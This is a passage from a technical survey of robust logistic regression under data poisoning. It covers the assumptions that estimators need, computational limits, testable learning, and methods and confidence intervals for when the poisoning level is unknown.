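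The lower bound took under four minutes per test point on average. Gupta and colleagues report a non-zero average bound on 10 of 15 datasets, although their table lists 11, and only four of the averages exceed 1. Many of the values are low because the data is split into parts. When a part has no more points than features, some linear classifier can almost always fit it, whatever the labels, so that part adds nothing to the sum.

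On Census Income, with 80,136 training points and 41 features, the lower bound had a median of 0 and an average of 87, but it exceeded 500 for 5% of the test points. The upper bound averaged 2,542. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels identified by the upper bound and retrained a linear classifier, the test point received the desired label only 33% of the time on this dataset, because a classifier can fit the changed labels well without being the one that training produces.

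## What has to be assumed about the clean data

A certificate needs no model of the clean data, but it doesn't bound the distance from β̂ to β*. The estimators designed to provide such a bound all require assumptions about the clean data. The table lists these assumptions and the part of the error due to poisoning, up to constant factors.

| Estimator | Clean features | Covariance known? | Bound on β*? | Adversary may change | Error from poisoning |
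|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical weighted and bounded-loss estimators | fixed number of features | no | no | features and labels | no bound at a fixed ε |
| RoLR | independent, normal, equal variances | yes, in effect | length 1 | features and labels | claimed order ε, but a counterexample exists |
| Robust gradient descent | bounded eighth moments | no | yes | can only add points | √(ε log d) |
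| Sever | bounded second moments, few points near any hyperplane | no | no | features and labels | ε^(1/4), in the loss |
| Sparse gradient method of Liu and colleagues | sub-Gaussian, k features matter | no | yes, in effect | features and labels | ε√k log(nd) |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | sub-Gaussian | no | yes | labels | ε log(1/ε) |
| The same after filtering | sub-Gaussian | yes | yes | features and labels | ε log(1/ε) |
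| Constrained maximum likelihood | length at most 1, smallest eigenvalue ξ | no | yes | labels | ε/(γξ) |

None of these estimators bounds the parameter error for arbitrary features, and no estimator could.

### Too few informative points

Suppose a hospital's model includes a feature for a mutation that 0.9% of patients carry, and an adversary can alter any 1% of the records. The adversary replaces the carriers' labels with coin flips. The file then looks the same whether the mutation's true weight is −5 or 5, so every estimator returns the same weight in both cases and errs by at least 5 in one of them. More records don't help, because the adversary can still alter 1% of them. If the user cannot rule out larger weights, the worst-case error has no limit. If the user knows that the weight lies between −B and B, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error for this weight than one that always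 returns zero.

The attack changes only labels, so having trusted features does not prevent it. A Huber adversary can achieve the same effect by adding points. The two cases differ only in the labels of the carriers, so their total variation distance is at most 0.9%, a difference the adversary can hide at ε = 1%.

A wrong weight for the mutation has little effect on predictions. The weight is irrelevant for the 99.1% of new patients without the mutation, and the other records still determine the other weights. Even a fit that gets the sign of the mutation's weight wrong mislabels at most an extra 0.9% of new patients. Bounding the parameter error therefore requires assumptions that aren't needed to bound the prediction error.

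The vulnerable direction can be a combination of features. If two blood tests agree for 99.1% of patients, the adversary can relabel the patients for whom the tests disagree. The poisoned data then show the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between the tests.

### Spread and thin tails

To rule out this attack, the fraction of clean points that carry information must be well above ε in every direction. A lower bound on the variance is not enough. If the hospital rescales the mutation feature so that its average square is 1, each carrier gets the value 10.5 and the attack still works. Pensia and colleagues give a more extreme example for linear regression, in which the features have variance 1 in every direction but almost every sample is all zeros.

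They therefore also assume bounded fourth moments. The rescaled mutation feature has a fourth moment of 111, compared with 3 for a normal feature of variance 1. If the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction, then by the Paley–Zygmund inequality at least 19% of the points lie more than half a standard deviation from zero in any direction. An adversary who controls 1% of the data cannot relabel all of these points.

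Thin tails also limit how hard the altered points can pull. If an adversary alters a share ε of the labels, the gradient in a direction v changes by at most

ε^(1−1/k) · (E|v·x|^k)^(1/k),

apart from sampling error, by Hölder's inequality. Dividing by the curvature of the loss bounds the error of ordinary maximum likelihood under label-only corruption. With only a limit on the variance (k = 2), the pull is bounded, but the curvature can still be tiny, as in the mutation example.

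For linear regression, Pensia and colleagues obtain the same exponent, 1 − 1/k, when the adversary also corrupts the features. They assume known covariance and noise independent of the features. They report that the exponent matches a known lower bound.

Heavy tails do not necessarily make the best possible error worse. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with features drawn from a family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed Laplace. Under Huber contamination, the best possible error is of order ε for every distribution in this family. The worse rates apply to an estimator that has to work for every distribution with k bounded moments.

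### A limit on the length of β*

Even with normal features, a limit on β* is still needed. Suppose the only feature is normal with variance 1 and the true slope is 12. About 4.6% of the clean labels disagree with the sign of the feature. An adversary with ε = 5% can change all of them, which makes the data perfectly separable. A true slope of 100 or 1,000 can lead to the same data, so no estimator can have a bounded error. This happens whenever the slope exceeds about 0.55/ε, which is 11 at ε = 5% and 55 at ε = 1%.

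The sign of the slope and the yes-or-no predictions remain correct in this example. Only the probabilities of points close to the boundary become unreliable, because a slope of 12 makes the label nearly certain everywhere else.

Below the threshold, the guarantees still depend on the limit, through the smallest curvature it allows. Setting the limit to 10 when 2 would be enough makes the guarantee much weaker, and there is no guarantee if the limit is 2 but β* has length 3.

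### Which costs are statistical and which computational

An assumption can be necessary because the data would not contain enough information without it, or only because no fast algorithm could extract the information without it. For linear regression with normal features, theorists have largely worked out which reason applies. None of the results in the next table is a theorem about logistic regression.

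| What the adversary may corrupt | Best possible error | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, by amounts unrelated to the features | tends to zero | tends to zero, but may need more data |
| Responses, at most a share ε at each feature value | tends to zero, very slowly | order ε |
| Responses, a share ε on average | order ε | order ε, up to a logarithm |
| Features and responses, covariance known | order ε | order ε |
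| Features and responses, covariance unknown | order ε | √ε, unless the sample has about d² points |

The evidence about fast algorithms comes mostly from the statistical query model. An algorithm in this model chooses bounded functions and receives their averages over the data, each with a small error, but has no access to individual points. Gradient descent and many other methods work this way, so a lower bound in the model rules out most known techniques, though not every possible algorithm.

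The second row shows the largest gap. The best possible error from poisoning is of order

ε/√log(nε²/d)

once nε²/d is large. With a million points, 100 features and ε = 10%, the denominator is only about 2.1. Laplace features improve it to about 4.6, because more points then lie far out, where the signal outweighs the corruption. To reach a smaller error δ, a statistical query algorithm needs a sample of about d^(cε²/δ²) points for some constant c, or else exponentially many queries. Reducing the target from ε to ε/3 multiplies the exponent by nine. Diakonikolas and colleagues also correct a claim from 2020 that clean features bring no improvement at all. The construction behind that claim had altered the distribution of the features.

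The first row allows far more corruption. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which only a share α of the responses is clean and the errors in the rest are independent of the features. If the clean responses contain no noise, about d/α points determine the weights exactly, even when α is far below one half. The best known fast algorithms need about d/α² points. With 100 features and α = 10%, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000. The paper's lower bound for statistical query algorithms grows as √d/α², so the 1/α² factor looks unavoidable for fast algorithms, though it may be possible to improve the dependence on d.

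In the last row, knowing the covariance buys only speed, because the information is in the data either way.

Logistic regression differs from this picture in at least two ways. Random flips at a rate of one half make yes-or-no labels useless, so logistic regression can never tolerate a majority of bad labels. And when the adversary corrupts at most a share ε of the labels at each feature value, the error in the length of β* stays of order ε even with unlimited data. For example, an adversary could make the slopes of 1 and 1.26 look identical. With normal features and ε below one half, however, unlimited data would determine the direction of β* exactly, because the adversary cannot disguise the nearly certain labels far from the boundary. The linear-regression results do not show how many points this takes or whether a fast algorithm could do it.

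### When the logistic model is wrong

If the clean data do not follow a logistic model, there may be no β* to recover. An estimator that resists strong contamination can tolerate a total deviation of ε from that model, but real data may deviate more, and in ways other than extra noise.

Suppose yes is the more likely label when the first of two features is positive, and no when it is negative. The more likely label occurs 60% of the time at (1, −3) and (−1, 3), and 99% of the time at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A logistic fit without an intercept gives the features weights of 2.5 and 0.7. The second weight is positive only because the labels are noisier at some points than at others. As a result, the fit predicts no at (0.5, −3), where yes is more likely.

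Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, give a guarantee for data like these. They start from a model in which the probability of a yes rises with β*·x along a curve that need not be logistic or known to the user. An adversary may then make the more likely label at any x more likely still, by any amount, or less likely by up to ζ. The features can have any distribution within a ball of radius 1. The guarantee is

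prediction error ≤ error of β* under the unaltered model + ζ + a small tolerance.

If predictions from β* would be wrong 20% of the time under the unaltered model and ζ is 5%, the error is at most 25% plus the tolerance.

The parameter ζ equals the poisoning level only if the adversary controls at most a share ε of the labels at every feature value. Chen and colleagues motivate a similar restriction with crowdsourcing. If an agency assigns labelling tasks at random and 5% of the workers are malicious, those workers cannot choose which points they corrupt. An adversary who can choose its points could concentrate them all on one kind of patient, and the share of corrupted labels in that group would be far above ζ.

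Their algorithms replace the logistic loss with one that charges (1 − λ)|β·x| for a wrong prediction and credits λ|β·x| for a right one. If labels at x disagree with β* with probability η, the expected loss of β* there is

|β*·x| · ((1 − λ)η − λ(1 − η)) = |β*·x| · (η − λ).

This is negative wherever η is below λ, so β* has a negative average loss on every subset of the data. If a candidate has a positive loss on some subset, such as the points close to its boundary, β* does better there, so the algorithm adjusts the candidate. This works directly when the noise has a uniform limit. In the general model, the noise varies between regions, so the algorithm divides the space into regions, gives each a fixed label, and keeps splitting and merging them.

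The general version therefore outputs a map of regions, not a weight vector, and its guarantee doesn't cover β̂. The guarantee also doesn't improve when the labels are cleaner than the model predicts. Chen and colleagues prove that matching the best linear rule on arbitrary features takes more than polynomially many statistical queries, even when the probability of a flip is below one half everywhere.

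In one paper's synthetic experiment, logistic regression learned a direction nearly perpendicular to the true one when the noise differed between two groups. On census data, adding noise to the labels outside a minority group made some standard methods' predictions for that group much worse, but the paper's own method avoided this.

### Prediction when the adversary chooses the labels

Dropping the restriction on ζ makes the problem computationally harder. Chen and colleagues cite Amit Daniely's 2016 result that, under standard complexity assumptions, it is computationally hard to find a linear rule that does even slightly better than random guessing when the features can have any distribution and an adversary chooses which labels to change.

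If the clean labels follow a linear rule exactly, a user with unlimited computing power can keep the error on new points to at most 2ε, apart from sampling error. The user picks the linear rule with the fewest errors on the poisoned file. The true rule is wrong on at most a share ε of the file, so the chosen rule is too. The chosen rule may also be wrong on the clean points that the adversary removed, which make up another ε.

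*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomised predictions can achieve lower error than fixed ones. Suppose two rules differ at only one feature vector, which accounts for a fraction 2ε of the clean data. The adversary relabels half of those points, so under either rule the poisoned data contains equally many ones and zeros there. A fixed answer is wrong on a fraction 2ε of new points under one of the rules, while a coin flip is wrong on a fraction ε on average under both. At ε = 5%, the best possible errors are as follows.

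| Setting | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| Fixed predictions | 10% |
| Randomised, adversary replaces points, feature distribution unknown | 7.5% |
| Randomised, adversary replaces points, feature distribution known | 5% |
| Randomised, adversary changes labels only | 5% |

Knowing the feature distribution helps the user detect deletions. A clean sample of unlabeled feature vectors is enough, so the user does not need a formula for the distribution. For example, a hospital that distrusts its recorded diagnoses might still have trustworthy measurements from another source.

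Blanc's method for a known distribution requires an infeasible search, which *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* removed in September 2026. For each candidate rule, the new method estimates the share of the data an adversary would have had to change if that rule were true. It then builds a randomised prediction whose error against each candidate is at most the share estimated for that candidate. The true rule is one of the candidates, and the adversary changed at most a share ε of the data, so the error against the true rule is at most ε plus a tolerance τ.

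The method still calls a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard for linear rules. A second version avoids this routine when the features have thin enough tails, but even with normal features its running time is about d^(1/τ²). At τ = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so the result is only of theoretical interest. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives a running time of a practical form when each feature is +1 or −1, but it guarantees only an error that is some power of ε.

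These results assume noiseless clean labels, which a logistic model does not produce. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) allows noisy labels when the adversary can only add points, even if the added points outnumber the clean ones. Its bound on the clean error is the number of mistakes the best rule makes on the whole dataset, divided by the number of clean points, plus a tolerance. For a normal feature with a slope of 1, where 32% of clean labels disagree with the best rule, the bound at ε = 5% is about 37%.

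Their filter looks for a polynomial of the features that is small on average in a clean unlabelled sample but large in the file, removes the points where the polynomial is largest, and repeats. Sever uses the same idea with a single direction of the gradients instead of a polynomial.

### Checking the assumptions on poisoned data

A user sees only the poisoned file, so the assumptions about the clean data are hard to verify. Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, builds a check into the algorithm. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, state two requirements:

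- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts the data, its prediction rule is, with high probability, within a small tolerance of the best linear rule, whether or not the assumptions hold.
- Completeness: if the assumptions do hold, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

Soundness is defined on the distribution that produced the file, poison included, but it also limits error on clean data. If the clean and poisoned distributions are within total variation distance ε, any rule's error differs between them by at most ε. An accepted rule's clean error therefore exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most 2ε plus the tolerance. At ε = 5%, the 2ε term is ten percentage points.

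However, an attacker can make the algorithm reject the data. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) points out that the usual definition permits rejection after even a tiny violation of the distributional assumption. Tolerant testable learning requires the algorithm to accept whenever the feature distribution is close to the assumed one. Klivans and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms of this kind for linear rules, and for combinations of them, under any fixed log-concave distribution, such as the normal. Their running time is polynomial in d for a fixed tolerance.

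Goel and colleagues test the label noise as well as the features. Their algorithm fits a linear rule and then must confirm that no other rule does better. Checking every direction would take exponential time, so the algorithm divides the space into thin strips parallel to the fitted boundary. Within each strip, it compares simple averages, such as the average product of a few features, with their values under a normal distribution. If they match, the share of points on which the fitted rule disagrees with any other rule must be nearly proportional to the angle between the two rules. When the algorithm accepts, its certificate holds for any dataset, even one an adversary wrote. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers the same problem for rules with an intercept.

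The algorithm is fast only if the probability of a flipped label stays a fixed distance below one half. Logistic labels violate this condition because they are almost coin flips near the boundary. In the extreme case, β* = 0, every label is a fair coin flip. Learning is then trivial, since every rule is wrong half the time, but Goel and colleagues prove that testing is hard. To accept such data, an algorithm must certify that no linear rule does noticeably better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can distinguish certain datasets that contain a good rule from coin flips. The same difficulty applies to any test that must accept all logistic data with normal features, since this includes the case β* = 0.

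Testable learning concerns predictions, but for the parameter error a user can at least check the tails of the recorded features, including those of the bad points. If no fraction ε of the points has a large average component in any direction, the bad points cannot pull the fit far. Checking every direction separately is infeasible, but convex optimisation can certify sub-Gaussian tails in all directions at once. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches how to turn such a certificate into a testable learner.

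Without a trusted sample for comparison, a user can't tell from the file which clean points the adversary deleted. The user can't learn the limit on β* from the file either, because a slope of 12 fits the separable file above as well as one of 1,000, although the separability is itself a warning. The rare mutation is easier to spot, since only 0.9% of patients in the file carry it. A user who knows that the adversary controls 1% of the records can disregard the mutation's weight, but without knowing the poisoning level, the user can't tell whether 0.9% is too few.

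## When the poisoning level is unknown

Most of the robust estimators with an error bound need the user to state a poisoning level. RoLR, robust gradient descent, trimmed maximum likelihood and the version of Sever that its designers tested all need one. Constrained maximum likelihood and the classical estimators do not need one.

A guarantee no longer holds if the user states a poisoning level below the true one, and it weakens if the stated level is too high. Suppose an adversary controls 1% of the data and a cautious user states 20%. A bound proportional to the stated level ε becomes 20 times as large, a bound of order ε log(1/ε) seven times, and a bound of order √ε about 4.5 times. Overstating the level can also bias the fit, as happens when a method trims too much data.

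### Why the data do not reveal the level

If an adversary draws its points from the clean distribution, the dataset looks the same whether ε is 0 or 10%, so no calculation on it can recover ε. These points do no harm, but harmful ones can be just as hard to detect.

*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) discusses the simplest case, a logistic regression with only an intercept. If 10% of the recorded labels are ones, the file may be free of poison, with 10% ones in the clean data. Or the clean data may contain no ones, and all the ones in the file come from an adversary with ε = 10%.

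The same problem affects slopes. Labels that exactly follow a logistic curve with slope 1 may be clean, or the true slope may be 1.2, with an adversary controlling 5% of the labels at each feature value.

The data can sometimes establish a lower bound on the poisoning level, for instance when a tenth of the records contain impossible values, but an upper bound requires restricting what the adversary can do. One such restriction is to assume that the adversary flips labels at random at a constant rate. The observed label frequencies then level off visibly short of 0 and 1 where the log-odds are extreme enough.

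### Why cross-validation picks the wrong level

Users normally choose a setting like this by cross-validation. They fit the model at several settings on part of the data and keep the setting with the lowest average loss on the rest. Prasad and colleagues point out that this fails when the held-out part contains outliers too.

The earlier trimming example shows how badly cross-validation can choose the poisoning level. With a true slope of 1 and an adversary who flips 5% of the labels, trimmed maximum likelihood gave slopes of 0.38, 0.63, 0.93 and 1.54 at stated levels of 0, 2.5, 5 and 10%. The held-out points contain the same share of flipped labels. With plenty of data, the slope with the lowest average loss on those points is 0.38, because maximum likelihood without trimming minimizes that same loss on the poisoned distribution. Cross-validation therefore selects no trimming, which is the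 worst of the four choices.

A robust average of the held-out losses would avoid this, but Prasad and colleagues note that robust mean estimators also need a specified poisoning level. A small trusted sample solves the problem. In this example, about 200 clean points would usually be enough to choose 0.93 over 0.38.

### Running the estimator on a grid of levels

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for using a robust estimator when the poisoning level is unknown. The method treats the estimator as a black box that takes a stated level ε and has a known, non-decreasing error function f. If ε is at least the true level, the estimate is within f(ε) of the true value. If ε is too low, the estimate can be anything.

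1. Start from the highest level the estimator can tolerate and divide it repeatedly by a fixed factor, such as 2.
2. Run the estimator once at each of these levels.
3. Say that two levels a and b agree if their estimates are at most f(a) + f(b) apart.
4. Return the estimate from the smallest level that agrees with every larger level.

If two assumed poisoning levels are both high enough, their estimates must be close to each other, because both are close to the true coefficients. So if the estimates are too far apart, the lower level must be too low.

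Here is an invented example with a single weight and the error function f(ε) = 3.5ε.

| Level | Estimate | f | Agrees with all larger levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.70 | yes, there are none |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.35 | yes: 0.20 apart, 1.05 allowed |
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.175 | yes: 0.08 and 0.28 apart, 0.525 and 0.875 allowed |
| 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.0875 | no: 0.82 from the estimate at 0.05, 0.2625 allowed |

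The rule picks 0.05 and returns 1.02.

To prove that this works, let α be the smallest grid level that is at least the true level, and let b be the level the rule picks. Every grid level from α upwards is at least the true level, so α agrees with all the larger ones. Since b is the smallest level with that property, b is at most α. If b is smaller than α, it must also agree with α, so the two estimates are at most f(b) + f(α) apart, which is at most 2f(α). If b equals α, the two estimates are the same. The estimate at α is within f(α) of the truth, so by the triangle inequality the returned estimate is within 3f(α) of the truth.

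A variant reduces the factor from 3 to 2. It draws a ball of radius f(ε) around each estimate, finds the smallest level whose ball shares a common point with the balls of all larger levels, and returns any such point. All the balls from α upwards contain the truth, so the chosen level is again at most α. The returned point and the truth therefore both lie within f(α) of the estimate at α, which puts them at most 2f(α) apart. Jain and colleagues warn that finding a common point can be hard in a general metric space. For weight vectors and Euclidean distance, it is a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

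No rule can have a factor below 2. Suppose there are two levels with guaranteed errors of 1 and 0.01, and the estimates are 0 at the higher level and 1.01 at the lower. If the lower level covers the actual poisoning, the truth may be 1. If only the higher level does, the truth may be −1. The estimates are the same in both cases, so a rule with factor c must return a single number within 0.01c of 1 and within c of −1. Since 1 and −1 are 2 apart, c must be at least 2/1.01. Shrinking the smaller error brings this bound arbitrarily close to 2.

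The grid raises the error bound because the true level usually falls between two grid levels. With a factor of 2 between levels and f proportional to ε, the bound can rise from 3f(ε) to 6f(ε), where ε is the true level. A factor of 1.1 nearly removes this increase, but covering the range from 20% down to 0.1% then takes 57 runs instead of nine. If each run's guarantee can fail with some small probability, these probabilities also add up across runs.

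The idea goes back to Oleg Lepskii's work in the early 1990s on choosing how much to smooth a curve. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025), for example, uses Lepskii's method so that a mean estimator no longer needs to be given the contamination level, losing a constant factor in the process.

### The grid rule on logistic regression

Jain and colleagues leave regression for later work. Their proof applies unchanged to any estimator with a suitable f, and trimmed maximum likelihood seems to have one, since its error is at most Cε log(1/ε) whenever the stated level is at least the true one. But step 3 requires a numerical value for f, and Awasthi and colleagues don't specify C, which depends on the limit on the length of β*. The bound for robust gradient descent also contains unspecified constants, as well as the feature covariance.

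If the guess for f is too small, good estimates fail the test and the rule selects a poisoning level that is too high. If the guess is too large, estimates from levels that are far too low pass the test.

The slopes from the trimming example can be used to test the rule. A different attack at the same 5% level pushed the trimmed slope to about 2.3, an error of 1.3, so C must be at least 1.3/0.15, or about 8.7. With that value, f is 2.0 at a level of 10%, 1.3 at 5% and 0.8 at 2.5%. The estimates at those levels are 1.54, 0.93 and 0.63, which agree comfortably under the rule. The estimates at lower levels agree too, so the rule selects the lowest level in the grid, where the slope is close to 0.38. This is practically the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, and its error is 0.62, compared with 0.07 at the correct level.

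This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error of up to 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. The function f has to bound the error under the worst attack, so the rule cannot detect damage from a milder one.

Jain and colleagues have a remedy for an error function f that depends on the unknown parameter. To estimate the density of links in a random network, they first run the estimator at the highest level, use the crude result to bound f, and then apply the grid rule. In logistic regression, the crude result would have to bound the length of β*. The remedy helps when the crude estimate is already fairly good. In the earlier example of robust gradient descent, where the limit on the length was 10, the parameter error could be as large as 8, so a crude estimate of length 1 would lower the limit only to 9.

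### Two unknown quantities

The grid rule requires that only one input be unknown. Jain and colleagues show that with two unknown inputs, such a rule may not exist. Suppose each input is either low or high, and the guaranteed error is 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 0 when both inputs are high, 1 when only the second is high, and −1 when only the first is high. A true value of 1 is consistent with the second case, and a true value of −1 with the third. The guaranteed error is 0 in both cases, so a rule that stays within any constant factor of the guaranteed error would have to return both 1 and −1 at once.

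They also show by example that a user who knows neither the poisoning level ε nor the standard deviation σ of the clean data cannot always estimate a mean as accurately as a user who knows one of them. Knowing either allows an error of order σ√ε. Suppose a user who knows neither wants to match this error up to a constant factor, plus a tolerance of 1, and sees data that are 90% 0s and 10% 21s. The clean data might all be 0, with an adversary having poisoned 10% of them. Then σ is 0, so the estimate must be within 1 of 0. Or there might be no poison, and the true mean is 2.1. Then ε is 0, so the estimate must be within 1 of 2.1. The user cannot tell which case is true, and no estimate is within 1 of both 0 and 2.1.

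Logistic regression has the same difficulty if both ε and the length of β* are unknown. Suppose there is one feature, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If β* = 0, the clean labels are coin flips, and an adversary who controls 5% of the labels can make the data look exactly like clean data with a slope of 0.1. Given unlimited data, a user who knew that the length was 0 would return 0 with no error, and a user who knew that the data were clean would return 0.1 with no error. No single rule can match both users' errors, even up to a constant factor. The two answers differ by only 0.1, however, and the problem disappears if the user fixes a limit on the length in advance, which the guarantee for trimmed maximum likelihood already requires. Then ε is the only unknown, provided the adversary changes only labels or the user knows the feature covariance.

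### A tournament between fits

Prasad and colleagues choose the level differently. They run robust gradient descent at several levels and let the resulting models compete in pairs on held-out data. For models j and k, the procedure is:

1. Find the region where model j gives a data point a higher probability density than model k does.
2. Count the share of held-out points that fall in this region.
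3. Compute the probability that each model assigns to the region. The model whose figure is closer to the observed share wins.

The final estimate is the model that loses the fewest comparisons. Outliers in the held-out data do limited harm because a share ε of bad points can change the count in step 2 by at most ε, however extreme they are, whereas their effect on an average loss has no limit.

Step 3 requires more knowledge than fitting the model does, because the user must average over clean features to compute the probability of the region. A logistic model gives the probability of a label at a given x, but not the distribution of the features. Step 1 does not need this distribution, since the feature density is the same for both models and cancels. If the adversary can corrupt only labels, the user can use the recorded features for step 3. If the adversary can change features, the user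 needs the distribution of the clean features or a trusted unlabelled sample.

In the trimming example, the region for any two positive slopes is the set of points whose label agrees with the sign of the feature, or its complement. In the clean data 67.5% of the labels agree, and after the attack 62.5% do. The four fitted slopes of 0.38, 0.63, 0.93 and 1.54 predict 57.4%, 61.8%, 66.5% and 73.9%. The tournament chooses 0.63 because its prediction is closest to 62.5%. This is better than the 0.38 from cross-validation, but it is not the best candidate, because the attack lowered the share of labels that agree.

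The theory guarantees a model close to the true one in total variation distance. This implies a small parameter error only where total variation distance and parameter error are roughly equivalent. For large weights they are far from equivalent. For example, slopes of 12 and 1,000 predict nearly the same labels.

Prasad and colleagues report tournament results only for linear regression. When the true poisoning level was 10%, the tournament's choice had roughly the same error as a run given that level, and the error did not grow with the number of features. The outliers were as conspicuous as those in their logistic test.

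### Reweighting with an upper bound

Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, ask the user only for an upper bound ε̄ on the level. Their method gives each point a weight πᵢ, with weights that sum to 1, and minimises

Σ πᵢ · (loss of point i), subject to −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ ≥ log((1 − ε̄)n),

over the weights and β together. The left side of the constraint is the entropy of the weights. Equal weights on all n points have entropy log n, and equal weights on a fraction 1 − ε̄ of them just meet the limit. For a given β, the best weights are proportional to e^(−loss/λ), where ε̄ determines λ. The algorithm starts with equal weights and alternates between a weighted logistic fit and new weights.

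This is a soft form of trimming, and its bias is the same but stronger. With clean data that is 70% ones, an intercept-only model, and ε̄ = 10%, the entropy constraint lets the method shift weight from zeros to ones until the estimated probability of a one reaches 89%, compared with 78% under hard trimming. Osama and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a critical point of the objective, but they don't bound its distance to β*.

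Osama and colleagues ran two classification tests. The first was a simulation with two features and 100 points, in which 5% of the data formed a tight cluster with the wrong label. They gave the method an upper bound of 30% on the share of poisoned data, and it estimated the direction of the boundary more accurately than ordinary logistic regression or Sever did. The second test used data on 683 breast tumours, with nine features for each tumour and 60% of the cases used for training. They relabelled 40 malignant training cases as benign, about 10% of the training set, and set the upper bound at 15%.

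| Method | Accuracy | Malignant cases found, of 97 | False alarms, of 177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 89.42% | 69 | 1 |
| Sever | 89.42% | 71 | 3 |
| Reweighting | 91.24% | 76 | 3 |

The gap in accuracy is five patients out of 274, on a single split of the data. The label changes were also all in the same direction, which suits a method that removes unlikely labels.

### Knowing how large the error is

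The rule can return a good estimate without showing how large its error is. In the invented grid example, it returns 1.02. If the true poisoning level is 5% or less, the true weight is within 0.175 of 1.02. If the level is 20%, we know only that the weight is within 0.7 of 1.30, so it could be as high as 2.00. The failed test shows that the level is above 2.5%, but the four estimates put no upper limit on it.

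Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, calculate what this ignorance costs for the mean of normal data with variance 1 under Huber contamination of at most 5%. The median needs no stated level and has an error of order 1/√n + ε. A user who knows ε can put an interval of that length around it. If the interval has to be valid at every level up to 5%, its length cannot be better than order

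1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

even when the data turn out to be clean.

Clean data with mean 0 look almost exactly like data with a small mean θ and 5% poison. The user can distinguish them only by points beyond about 0.05/θ, where the second case would produce more points than the first. The largest of a million normal values is about 5, so the user cannot rule out θ = 0.01, which is ten times the ordinary standard error. Ruling out a θ half as large would require a sample that reaches twice as far into the tail, which takes about 10²⁴ points.

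Luo and Gao also construct an interval with the optimal rate, using the quantiles of the data at many levels. It is better than a conservative interval of fixed length only in the limit, though they describe it as strictly better. For a million clean points and 95% coverage, their formula gives an interval about 0.9 long. Poison of up to 5% can move the median by at most 0.066, so the median plus or minus 0.07 is also valid at every level up to 5%, and it is only 0.14 long. With the constants in their formula, no realistic sample is large enough to make their interval the shorter one. A user who trusts the upper bound on the poisoning level is better off using that bound directly.

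For yes-or-no labels, the interval can fail to shrink as n grows. If the file has 10% ones and the level may be anything up to 10%, a valid interval for the true share must contain both 0 and 10%. Cho and colleagues find that not knowing the level does not widen the interval when the share is near 0 or 1. For example, if the file has only zeros, the true share is close to zero at any level below one half. An interval for a slope can also fail to shrink. In the earlier example, if up to 5% of the labels at each feature value may be bad, an interval based on a file that follows a slope of 1 must also contain 1.2.

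*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies linear regression in which the corruption of the responses is independent of the features. Its intervals don't require knowing ε, yet they are as short, up to a constant factor, as those of a user who knows it. This becomes impossible if the corruption may depend on the features, because clean data with a slope of 0 can then look exactly like data with a slope of 0.07 and 40% corrupted responses.

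*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) weakens the adversary in another way, letting it shift the means of some observations but not alter the measurement noise. Confidence intervals must still be wider when the poisoning level is unknown. If the noise variance σ² is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8). For a million points, n^(−1/8) is 0.18, compared with 0.001 for n^(−1/2).

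Computation also becomes an obstacle when there are many features. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the mean of d-dimensional normal data, where log(n/d) replaces log n. Not knowing ε has essentially no effect on the accuracy or computing time of estimating the mean. But to construct a confidence region of diameter 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that takes about d^(cm) samples to achieve, for some constant c, so halving the diameter quadruples the exponent.

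A user can always report the range for several assumed poisoning levels. The table does this for an intercept-only logistic regression under Huber contamination, when 55% of the labels in a very large dataset are ones.

| Assumed upper bound on the level | True share of ones | True log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.5 to 55.6% | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 5% | 52.6 to 57.9% | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| 10% | 50.0 to 61.1% | 0 to 0.45 |

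### What levels are realistic

Choosing a row of that table requires knowing where the data came from. For ordinary errors, Osama and colleagues cite an estimate from a standard textbook on robust statistics that outliers make up 1 to 10% of a routine dataset, and more if people collected the data in a hurry.

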